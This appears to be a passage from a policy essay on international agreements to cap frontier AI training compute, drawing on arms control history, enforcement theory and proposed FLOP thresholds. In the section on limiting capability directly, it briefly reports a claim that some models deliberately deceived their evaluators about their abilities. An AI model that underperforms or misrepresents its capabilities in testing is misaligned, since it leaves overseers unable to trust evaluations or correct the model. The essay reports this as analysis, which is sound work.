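Other governments went further in a written statement. On September 21 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 people: leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards,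 enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

That institution would have rules, monitoring and a formal organization, which are most of what the theory says a collaboration agreement needs. The text does not mention sanctions. It is not binding and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times reports in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not propose a slowdown outright, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

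The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the call. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) also lists India, Japan and South Korea as absent. Most of the countries that did sign have no company at the frontier of AI, so they would give up little under a limit on frontier training, which would mainly restrain others. Their support still shows that countries a catastrophe would harm want verification. The pattern is not exact, because several countries outside the call are also far behind the United States and China.

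### Refusing to go first, or refusing any limit

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much sign of waiting for the other to act first. In September Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

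A government that holds those views may not prefer joint restraint to a race. Oye calls this situation Deadlock, and no agreement can fix it.

China's position is less clear. When reporters asked about the calls to slow down, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and he urged all parties to promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a joint limit. But Amodei had not offered China equal terms. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, and he wanted the restrictions on chip sales to China to continue. The proposal would have had China slow down while staying short of chips, so its hostile answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit that bound both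 countries equally.

The two governments may not be in Deadlock. A government that would accept a limit might hide this to get better terms, and Trump's objection to "globalist" rules may leave room for a deal between the two governments. A government that thinks nobody could verify a limit has no reason to ask for one. War on the Rocks cites both the difficulty of detecting cheating and uncertainty about future military advantages as obstacles to arms control for AI. Better inspections would make cheating easier to detect, but they would not persuade a government that wants to keep the advantages. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, adds that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to welcome a freeze.

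Views inside each country also vary. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, although a domestic system could do that without limiting training.

The collaboration reading therefore explains the companies' behavior better than the governments'. The two governments agreed on an incident channel, which benefits both, but on nothing that either could gain by secretly breaking. Stein's distinction predicts this, but two governments in Deadlock could have behaved the same way. A public offer by either government to accept a verified limit would help distinguish the two cases, even if the other rejected it. Neither government appeared to have made such an offer by the end of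 November.

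## What did arms control agreements need in order to hold?

Governments have sometimes accepted limits, mostly on weapons, that each could gain by secretly breaking. These agreements are too few and too different from one another to settle whether Stein's theory is right, but they show what happened when the rules, monitoring, sanctions or organization fell short.

### Rules: the naval treaty of 1922

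In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships. It capped their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also set a standard way to weigh ships, excluding fuel, so that every navy's figures would be comparable. The signatories then scrapped or canceled dozens of ships.

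For cruisers, which are smaller warships, the rules set a limit of 10,000 tons per ship but no limit on the number of ships. All five navies built cruisers up to the size limit, and the race in cruisers continued until the 1930 London treaty capped the American, British and Japanese totals. A cap on the size of each training run would leave a similar gap if developers could do any number of runs below it.

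The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, and each navy reported its own figures. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were almost 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships. The US Navy defended the difference by citing a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships, so ambiguous wording played some part. The paper also lists the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, when the treaty no longer bound Japan.

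The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones that officials knew about or suspected. Inspectors could have caught the overweight cruisers, but a cruiser 20% over its limit did not decide the balance of power at sea. The treaty ended because Japan left openly. Japanese leaders resented having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States, a grievance that inspections could not have resolved. They gave notice in December 1934 and were free of the limits two years later.

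### Monitoring: germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not make or keep germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. Nobody has fixed those amounts, because a vaccine laboratory may need the same bacteria as a weapons laboratory. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

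The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the program inside a civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and in 1980 the United States said it suspected a violation. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. Other governments therefore needed about 5 years after the convention took effect to suspect a violation, and about 14 to be fairly sure of it.

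Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States also had a secret biological weapons program, though it had given up its offensive program in 1969. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, inspections could have helped by reassuring them about the United States as well as by exposing their own program, as the assurance argument would predict. They might have continued anyway, since being the only country with a weapon is also an advantage.

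The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because one banned missile is enough to prove a violation. Each country's inspectors visited the other's declared sites and watched it destroy its missiles. They could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and they kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country.

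Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. According to the United States, Russia began testing a new cruise missile of the type the treaty banned later that decade. American officials raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. By the time the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Russia had deployed the missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile.

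Inspections had ended, but continuing them might not have caught the new missile, since they covered sites declared for the old ones. The United States took a long time to find the missile with its own intelligence. The larger problem was that several more years passed between the accusation and any serious response. The treaty gave the United States no remedy except to complain or leave.

### How quickly nuclear inspectors try to notice

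Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, have numerical targets. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The *timeliness goal* is how quickly inspectors aim to detect that a state has diverted that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
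| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals differ because some materials need more processing than others before they can be used in a bomb. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched further, and plutonium in spent fuel must be chemically separated, so inspectors have more time to notice that either has gone missing.

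The IAEA's goal of detecting diverted plutonium within one month does not guarantee that others can intervene before a state builds a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki also used only about 6 kilograms, less than one "significant quantity", the amount whose diversion inspections aim to detect. The one-month goal still helps if it makes a state expect discovery soon after it acts.

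Inspectors also need to know where to look. Iraq passed inspections for years before inspectors discovered its secret nuclear weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the program was in buildings at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report on more of their nuclear industry and allow visits to undeclared places. An AI agreement that allowed inspections only at declared data centers would have the weakness that the Additional Protocol was meant to fix.

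### Sanctions: North Korea and Iran

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that their plutonium samples did not match North Korea's declaration. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production for about eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. When the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years between the inspectors' discovery and the test to respond, but they judged that a war would do too much harm and that milder penalties were not enough.

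The 2015 Iran deal was designed to solve both problems in advance. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. These cuts were meant to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to a year.

The negotiators also set deadlines for the response. The deal allowed at most 24 days to settle a disagreement between Iran and the inspectors over access to a suspected site. The dispute procedure for a complaint about a serious violation could take up to 35 days, and UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal notice to the Security Council. If each stage ran to its limit, the process would take 89 days, well within a year. However, sanctions would take longer to have an effect, and the process would start only when someone suspected a violation.

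Snapback, the return of sanctions, also got around the veto. Sanctions would come back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could block their return. Trade negotiators had already made a similar change in creating the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it, as Downs and colleagues point out.

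None of this stopped the United States from leaving the deal in May 2018 and restoring its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran lost most of the benefit it had been promised and began exceeding the limits in mid-2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and in 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and UN sanctions returned in late September, about six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

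The Iran nuclear deal made any cheating by Iran slow and easy to detect. It failed because it could punish only Iran, and because the United States, its strongest party, could leave without losing much. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the United States or China could leave as easily.

### Who does the watching

Some of these agreements relied on the parties to watch each other, and others relied on a formal organization. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains the difference by whether governments want to protect the victims of cheating and whether the victims can easily tell that someone has cheated.

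Trade agreements have little need for inspectors. The victims of a violation are usually companies that lose sales, and they complain to their governments, which can take the case to the WTO. In arms control, the victims are other states. They badly want to know about cheating, but a secret weapons program doesn't affect them until it produces a weapon. Insiders rarely expose such programs because governments classify the work. South Africa hid about 20 years of nuclear activity from the public, including building and dismantling its bombs.

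States in that position must either monitor each other or pay an organization to do it. Two states can monitor each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. When an agreement has many members, a shared agency like the IAEA costs less than separate inspections. Dai adds that a few states may care enough to pay for nearly all of the monitoring, so the system can survive even if the others contribute little.

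Like a hidden bomb program, a hidden training run may go unnoticed by outsiders until someone uses the model. By Dai's reasoning, an agreement between the United States and China could use national inspection teams, while a worldwide one would need an international agency. The Biological Weapons Convention fits her account poorly, because it had many members and hidden violations but its members created no inspectorate. They began negotiating one in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Dai's account is better at predicting who will monitor than whether states will agree to monitoring.

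### Punish or manage?

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much punishment matters. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements, because following a rule they have already adopted saves effort, they sign only treaties that serve their interests to some degree, and officials feel obliged to obey the law. Violations are often not deliberate. In their wider work, they attribute these to vague treaty language, governments that lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, and changes in social or economic conditions. They therefore favor settling disputes, helping governments comply and making behavior more visible. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organize and of doubtful use.

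Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They argue that states mostly sign undemanding treaties, much as a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut can still make few mistakes by switching to easier music. They argue that a treaty's *depth* should be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

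In one model, two countries start with 100% tariffs and agree on equal cuts. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5% cut. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows much faster than the value of the treaty, so enforcing it takes longer retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the same pattern would hold wherever the gain from cheating grows faster than the shared benefit.

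SALT, Stein's standard example of collaboration, was shallow on this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70% by 1985. Compliance with such limits is little evidence of whether states would keep a limit that seriously constrained them. The same objection would apply to an AI cap set well above anything a developer planned to train.

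Chayes and Chayes partly concede the point about selection, writing that states may refuse strict rules and settle for a looser agreement if they doubt that others will comply. They also admit that nobody can measure compliance with treaties in general, so a tendency to comply is an assumption rather than a finding.

Their best argument from arms control is that a Soviet missile defense system built in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defenses, would have provoked a far more hostile reaction than the same system built without a treaty. A smaller breach partly illustrates this. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude new strategic arms agreements until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted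 the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. There was no formal punishment, and persuasion contributed much to this outcome, but withholding new agreements was still a penalty.

The cases involving deep limits mostly support Downs and colleagues. The Soviet biological program was a large, deliberate deception, and better drafting or technical assistance would not have ended it. Most of the warship violations look deliberate too. The INF Treaty is harder to classify because it was deep and held for many years without formal sanctions, which seems to favor Chayes and Chayes. But in 1996 Downs and colleagues suggested that it looked deeper than it was, because the Soviet Union that would have built the missiles no longer existed. The treaty later failed after Russia again wanted such missiles, which is consistent with their view.

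Chayes and Chayes's claims about monitoring and the choice of rule are better supported, as the history of oil pollution by tankers shows. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from 3 to over 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. This was expensive, but inspectors could check it in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues note that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day, so the new rule worked partly because it made a penalty possible. An AI limit tied to hardware that inspectors can see might improve compliance in the same way.

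### The bargain before the limit

Even states that could enforce a limit must first agree on what it should be. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to Stein's sorting of problems into coordination and collaboration because most agreements involve both. States first bargain over the terms, which is a coordination problem with conflicting preferences, and then have to enforce them.

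His condition for enforcement is the continuous-time version of δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and it must hold for each state separately. The state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat, so its payoffs determine how much delay in detection the agreement can tolerate. If the terms in the earlier example gave one state 3.5 and the other 2.5, instead of 3 each, the limit could withstand only four quarters of unpunished cheating instead of six.

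A government that cares more about the future has less reason to cheat, but it also has more reason to hold out for good terms, because it expects to live with them for a long time and loses less by waiting. Fearon models the negotiation as a contest in which two states prefer different versions of a deal and each waits for the other to give in. In one example, the better version is worth 20% more than the worse one, with both measured relative to having no deal. If governments discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay can be a year, with a 63% chance of agreement within that time. If they discount it by 5%, the average delay doubles to two years. These are the worst cases in the model. States that can offer compromises may settle sooner, though theory does not guarantee it.

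Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, partly for fear of spying, and negotiations advanced once verification was possible without them. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests from outside, which helped produce the 1963 ban on such tests, and satellites made SALT possible. This supports the idea that states do not negotiate seriously over limits they cannot check, but Fearon doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. Dulles thought waiting would bring better terms. An American government that expected its lead in AI to grow could refuse a limit for the same reason, even if it preferred some agreement to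 an endless race.

Fearon's model also implies that states settle faster when an agreement's benefits will be short-lived, since they have less to gain by holding out. By that reasoning, a development pause of two or three years should be easier to negotiate than a permanent compute cap, particularly if neither side expected the terms to set a precedent.

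## What exactly would the rules have to limit?

Governments can comply with a compute cap only if it sets a specific number, and the published proposals differ by up to a factor of 1,000. MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes 10^27 in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) also uses 10^27. Most of the proposals add a lower threshold above which developers need a license or have to report what they are doing.

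| Proposal | Ban on training above | License, report or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, license above 10^17 |
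| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reporting above 10^18 |

Sources differ on whether the 10^25 figure is a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition, although one of them worked on both papers. The campaign group ControlAI would require developers to have a training license and a plan for reducing risks at 10^25.

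A misplaced threshold does much less harm in a licensing rule than in a ban. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) discusses thresholds as a way for the law to pick out models that warrant regulators' attention. If such a threshold catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money. A ban forbids useful models altogether if its threshold is too low, and may permit the model its drafters feared if the threshold is too high.

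An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the speed limits of 10^20 and 10^19 FLOP/s correspond to about 100,000 and 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. So if the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to training clusters, it is stricter than the plan's own cap.

### Which models would each cap forbid?

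Developers publish few exact figures, so these are estimates. Scher and colleagues give the numbers for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated the other two.

| Model | Training compute | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
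| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The MIRI draft would let companies keep running the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but it would bar them from training new ones with that much compute.

Aguirre noted in early 2025 that his proposed cap of 10^27 exceeded the compute of every existing model. Grok 4 used about half that amount a few months later, so if the largest runs doubled in the following year, they have now reached the cap. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the cap was a shallow limit in 2025 and becomes deeper as developers want to train larger models.

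A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be strict from the start, at a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues describe it as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. That is true of DeepSeek-V3, but the largest models used far more. They chose a low number because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces a dangerous system. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds another reason, that algorithms will improve between the drafting of the agreement and its entry into force.

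### Why the MIRI draft also limits clusters

The time a training run takes is

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved).

An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a cluster of 16 achieves half its peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2 years to reach 10^24. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take 40 years, and one the size of Grok 4's would take 1,000.

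Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft requires monitoring only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. For smaller clusters, it relies on how long a banned run would take. Someone using one could cross the 10^22 monitoring line unnoticed in about a week, but would need two years to break the ban. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower a run's count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

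Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double these times. They prefer 16 because few individuals own that many chips and because smaller clusters are harder to find.

A higher cap would be much easier to police. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in two years takes 160 H100s, while reaching 10^27 in the same time takes 16,000. Satellites can probably spot 16,000 chips if their owner makes no effort to hide them, but 160 chips would not be noticeable from outside. A lower cap would give governments a wider margin of safety but make violations much harder to find.

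### What wears a cap down

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap would allow increasingly capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in 2025, used about a seventh of the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023.

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, the parties would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two. By then, 16 H100s could do in 81 days what now takes them two years. After a little more than four years, matching the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP run would take less than 10^22 FLOP, which the draft lets anyone use without oversight.

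The rate of decline is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute requirement halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so after two years, matching a 10^24 FLOP training run could take anywhere from about 3.6×10^22 to 3×10^23 FLOP. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 a year for image recognition. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the overall factor was about 4 a year, which would give about 6×10^22 FLOP after two years.

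All of these figures describe progress without an agreement. Progress would probably slow under a strict cap, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

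Better chips create a different problem by making the cluster needed for a run smaller and cheaper, even though the number of operations stays the same. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30% a year in the cost of a given level of performance. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $120,000 in 2029, and many more people could afford them.

#### Training an existing model further

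Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining is the large initial run, and post-training is everything afterwards, such as training the model to follow instructions or solve problems. If a rule counted each stage's compute separately, developers could get around it by splitting one forbidden run into several permitted ones.

Aguirre's accounting rules are meant to prevent this by counting everything that contributed to the finished model. A post-trained model's total includes the compute used for the original model, the post-training, and any data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the compute of both. A small model distilled from Grok 4 would therefore count as more than 5×10^26 FLOP. The rules do not count trial models that people examine and discard, even though the developer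 learns from them.

Anyone can already download many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no treaty can recall the copies. The MIRI draft therefore bans post-training them with more than 10^23 FLOP, so that owners can make small changes but not large ones. The 16-chip limit protects this rule much less well than it protects the main cap. By the same run-time formula, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the agreement lets people keep without monitoring, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

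#### Computing when the model is in use

Some models give better answers when they use more computing on each question, for example by working through a long chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, made this approach prominent. A cap on training does not limit the computing used to answer questions.

Aguirre would therefore also cap how fast an AI system may run, at 10^20 FLOP/s. He worries about systems that think much faster than people can supervise. The MIRI draft mainly limits training. Scher and colleagues argue that it is easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous, such as AI research. In August 2025 they also judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at such research for this to matter much. That judgment is already doubtful, since Amodei's September 2026 case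 for a slowdown rested partly on AI's growing role in building its successors. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, an agreement made after AI can automate much of that research would also need to limit use.

#### Spreading a run over many sites

A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly. The MIRI draft forbids this because it treats chips networked for a shared task as one cluster. But an inspector who visited any one site would see only a cluster of permitted size.

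Slow connections used to make such a scheme impractical, since chips in a training run constantly exchange partial results. The draft relies on this in its rule that chips in separate machines also count as one cluster if their connection exceeds 25 gigabits a second, faster than internet connections outside data centers. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of comparable quality. They conclude that limits on connections between chips may soon become much less useful. They think regulators need to track total compute over time and across sites, because a counter on each chip would also miss a large run that a developer had split into small pieces.

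### Should an agreement ban research?

The parties could lower the limits every year as algorithms improve. But if algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, keeping the same two-year margin would mean cutting the largest unmonitored cluster allowed from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than 2 after two years and to 0.2 after four, which is within the range of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

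Their draft would slow the progress itself by restricting four kinds of research: training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

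The draft would also limit developers to a list of approved techniques in any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would read the code to check. An unfamiliar technique would be a sign that someone had been doing forbidden research. Governments could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because a small number of people matter most. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI that does not depend on huge training runs.

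Forbidden research would also be hard to define. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but a method for training a medical model with less compute might work for a general one too. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also judged work by its purpose, had a similar weakness. A secret research team needs less equipment than a secret training run, so its government could expect to hide it for longer. Inspectors would not read the code of runs below 10^22 FLOP. A team that found a tenfold efficiency improvement could use it in a run under that threshold to match the results of a 10^23 FLOP run, in about a week on 16 chips.

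Restricting research also raises free speech questions. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of nuclear weapons research, which American law has treated as secret from the moment of its creation since 1946. They acknowledge that it is unsettled whether the government may impose such secrecy on private citizens. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Their example of export controls on encryption is not very encouraging, because the United States largely gave those controls up in 1996.

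These are serious objections, and the paper itself calls research bans "normally a bad idea". Critics still need another way to keep the cap meaningful. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests, so that they could lower the cap whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Aguirre would also let an international agency lower the limit, and he expects caps to become harder to maintain over the following decade. Both approaches avoid restricting research, but the parties would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the agreement has to last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it falls by a factor of 9 over a two-year pause and about 59,000 over ten years.

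### Why not limit capability directly?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they settled for limiting compute because capabilities can be tested only after training, which is too late to prevent a violation.

The tests can also mislead. A model that designs a working weapon in a test clearly has that ability, but a failure proves less, because the testers may have prompted it badly or someone may later improve the model with better tools or more training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss the dangers nobody has thought of. According to Aguirre, some models have deliberately deceived their evaluators about their abilities. In an agreement between rivals, a state that tested its own models would also have a reason to test them gently, and its rival would have trouble proving that it had.

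Defining the forbidden capability is no easier. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Aguirre goes further towards a testable definition. He asks whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, the last meaning roughly the performance of a human expert. Light rules apply to a system strong in one of these, while a system strong in all three must have its safety plan approved before training. He classed GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor strong in intelligence. Judges could disagree about many such cases, and a developer would still have to guess the answer before training. The outright ban at the top of his scale avoids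 this difficulty because it applies to any model that exceeds the limits on compute or speed.

### When would a pause end?

A pause can use the simplest rule, a ban on starting training runs above a certain size. The rule doesn't require forecasting what a model will be able to do, and inspectors can look for prohibited activity. If the pause is short, algorithmic progress also has less time to undermine it.

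It is hard to say when a halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

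Governments would have to judge whether each of those conditions had been met. A government that was falling behind could insist that the science was ready, and one content with its position could keep asking for more evidence. Neither would need to lie, since experts already disagree about how hard the problem is. A fixed end date would avoid this argument, but developers would resume on schedule even if nobody had solved the problem that made them stop.

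## How could inspectors check a declared data center without learning its secrets?

No government would let a rival's inspectors read every file and watch every job at a data center that trains or runs frontier models, because the site also holds secrets the rival would like to have. Inspectors at a declared facility, one that a state has reported and opened to monitoring, therefore need checks that show whether its computing stays within the agreed limit and reveal very little else.

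### The risk of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. More access makes cheating easier to spot, but it can also teach the monitoring state things that would help it in a war or an arms race. With too little access, the inspected state cheats. With too much, the monitoring state may break the deal itself to exploit what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if

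lowest access that deters cheating ≤ highest access that is safe for the inspected state.

If inspections revealed only compliance, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could keep granting more access until the other state was sure to notice any cheating immediately, which would leave the other state no worse off than without an agreement. This assumes that the other state could respond as quickly as it could have without a deal, which is doubtful for AI if the agreement has locked or switched off that state's chips.

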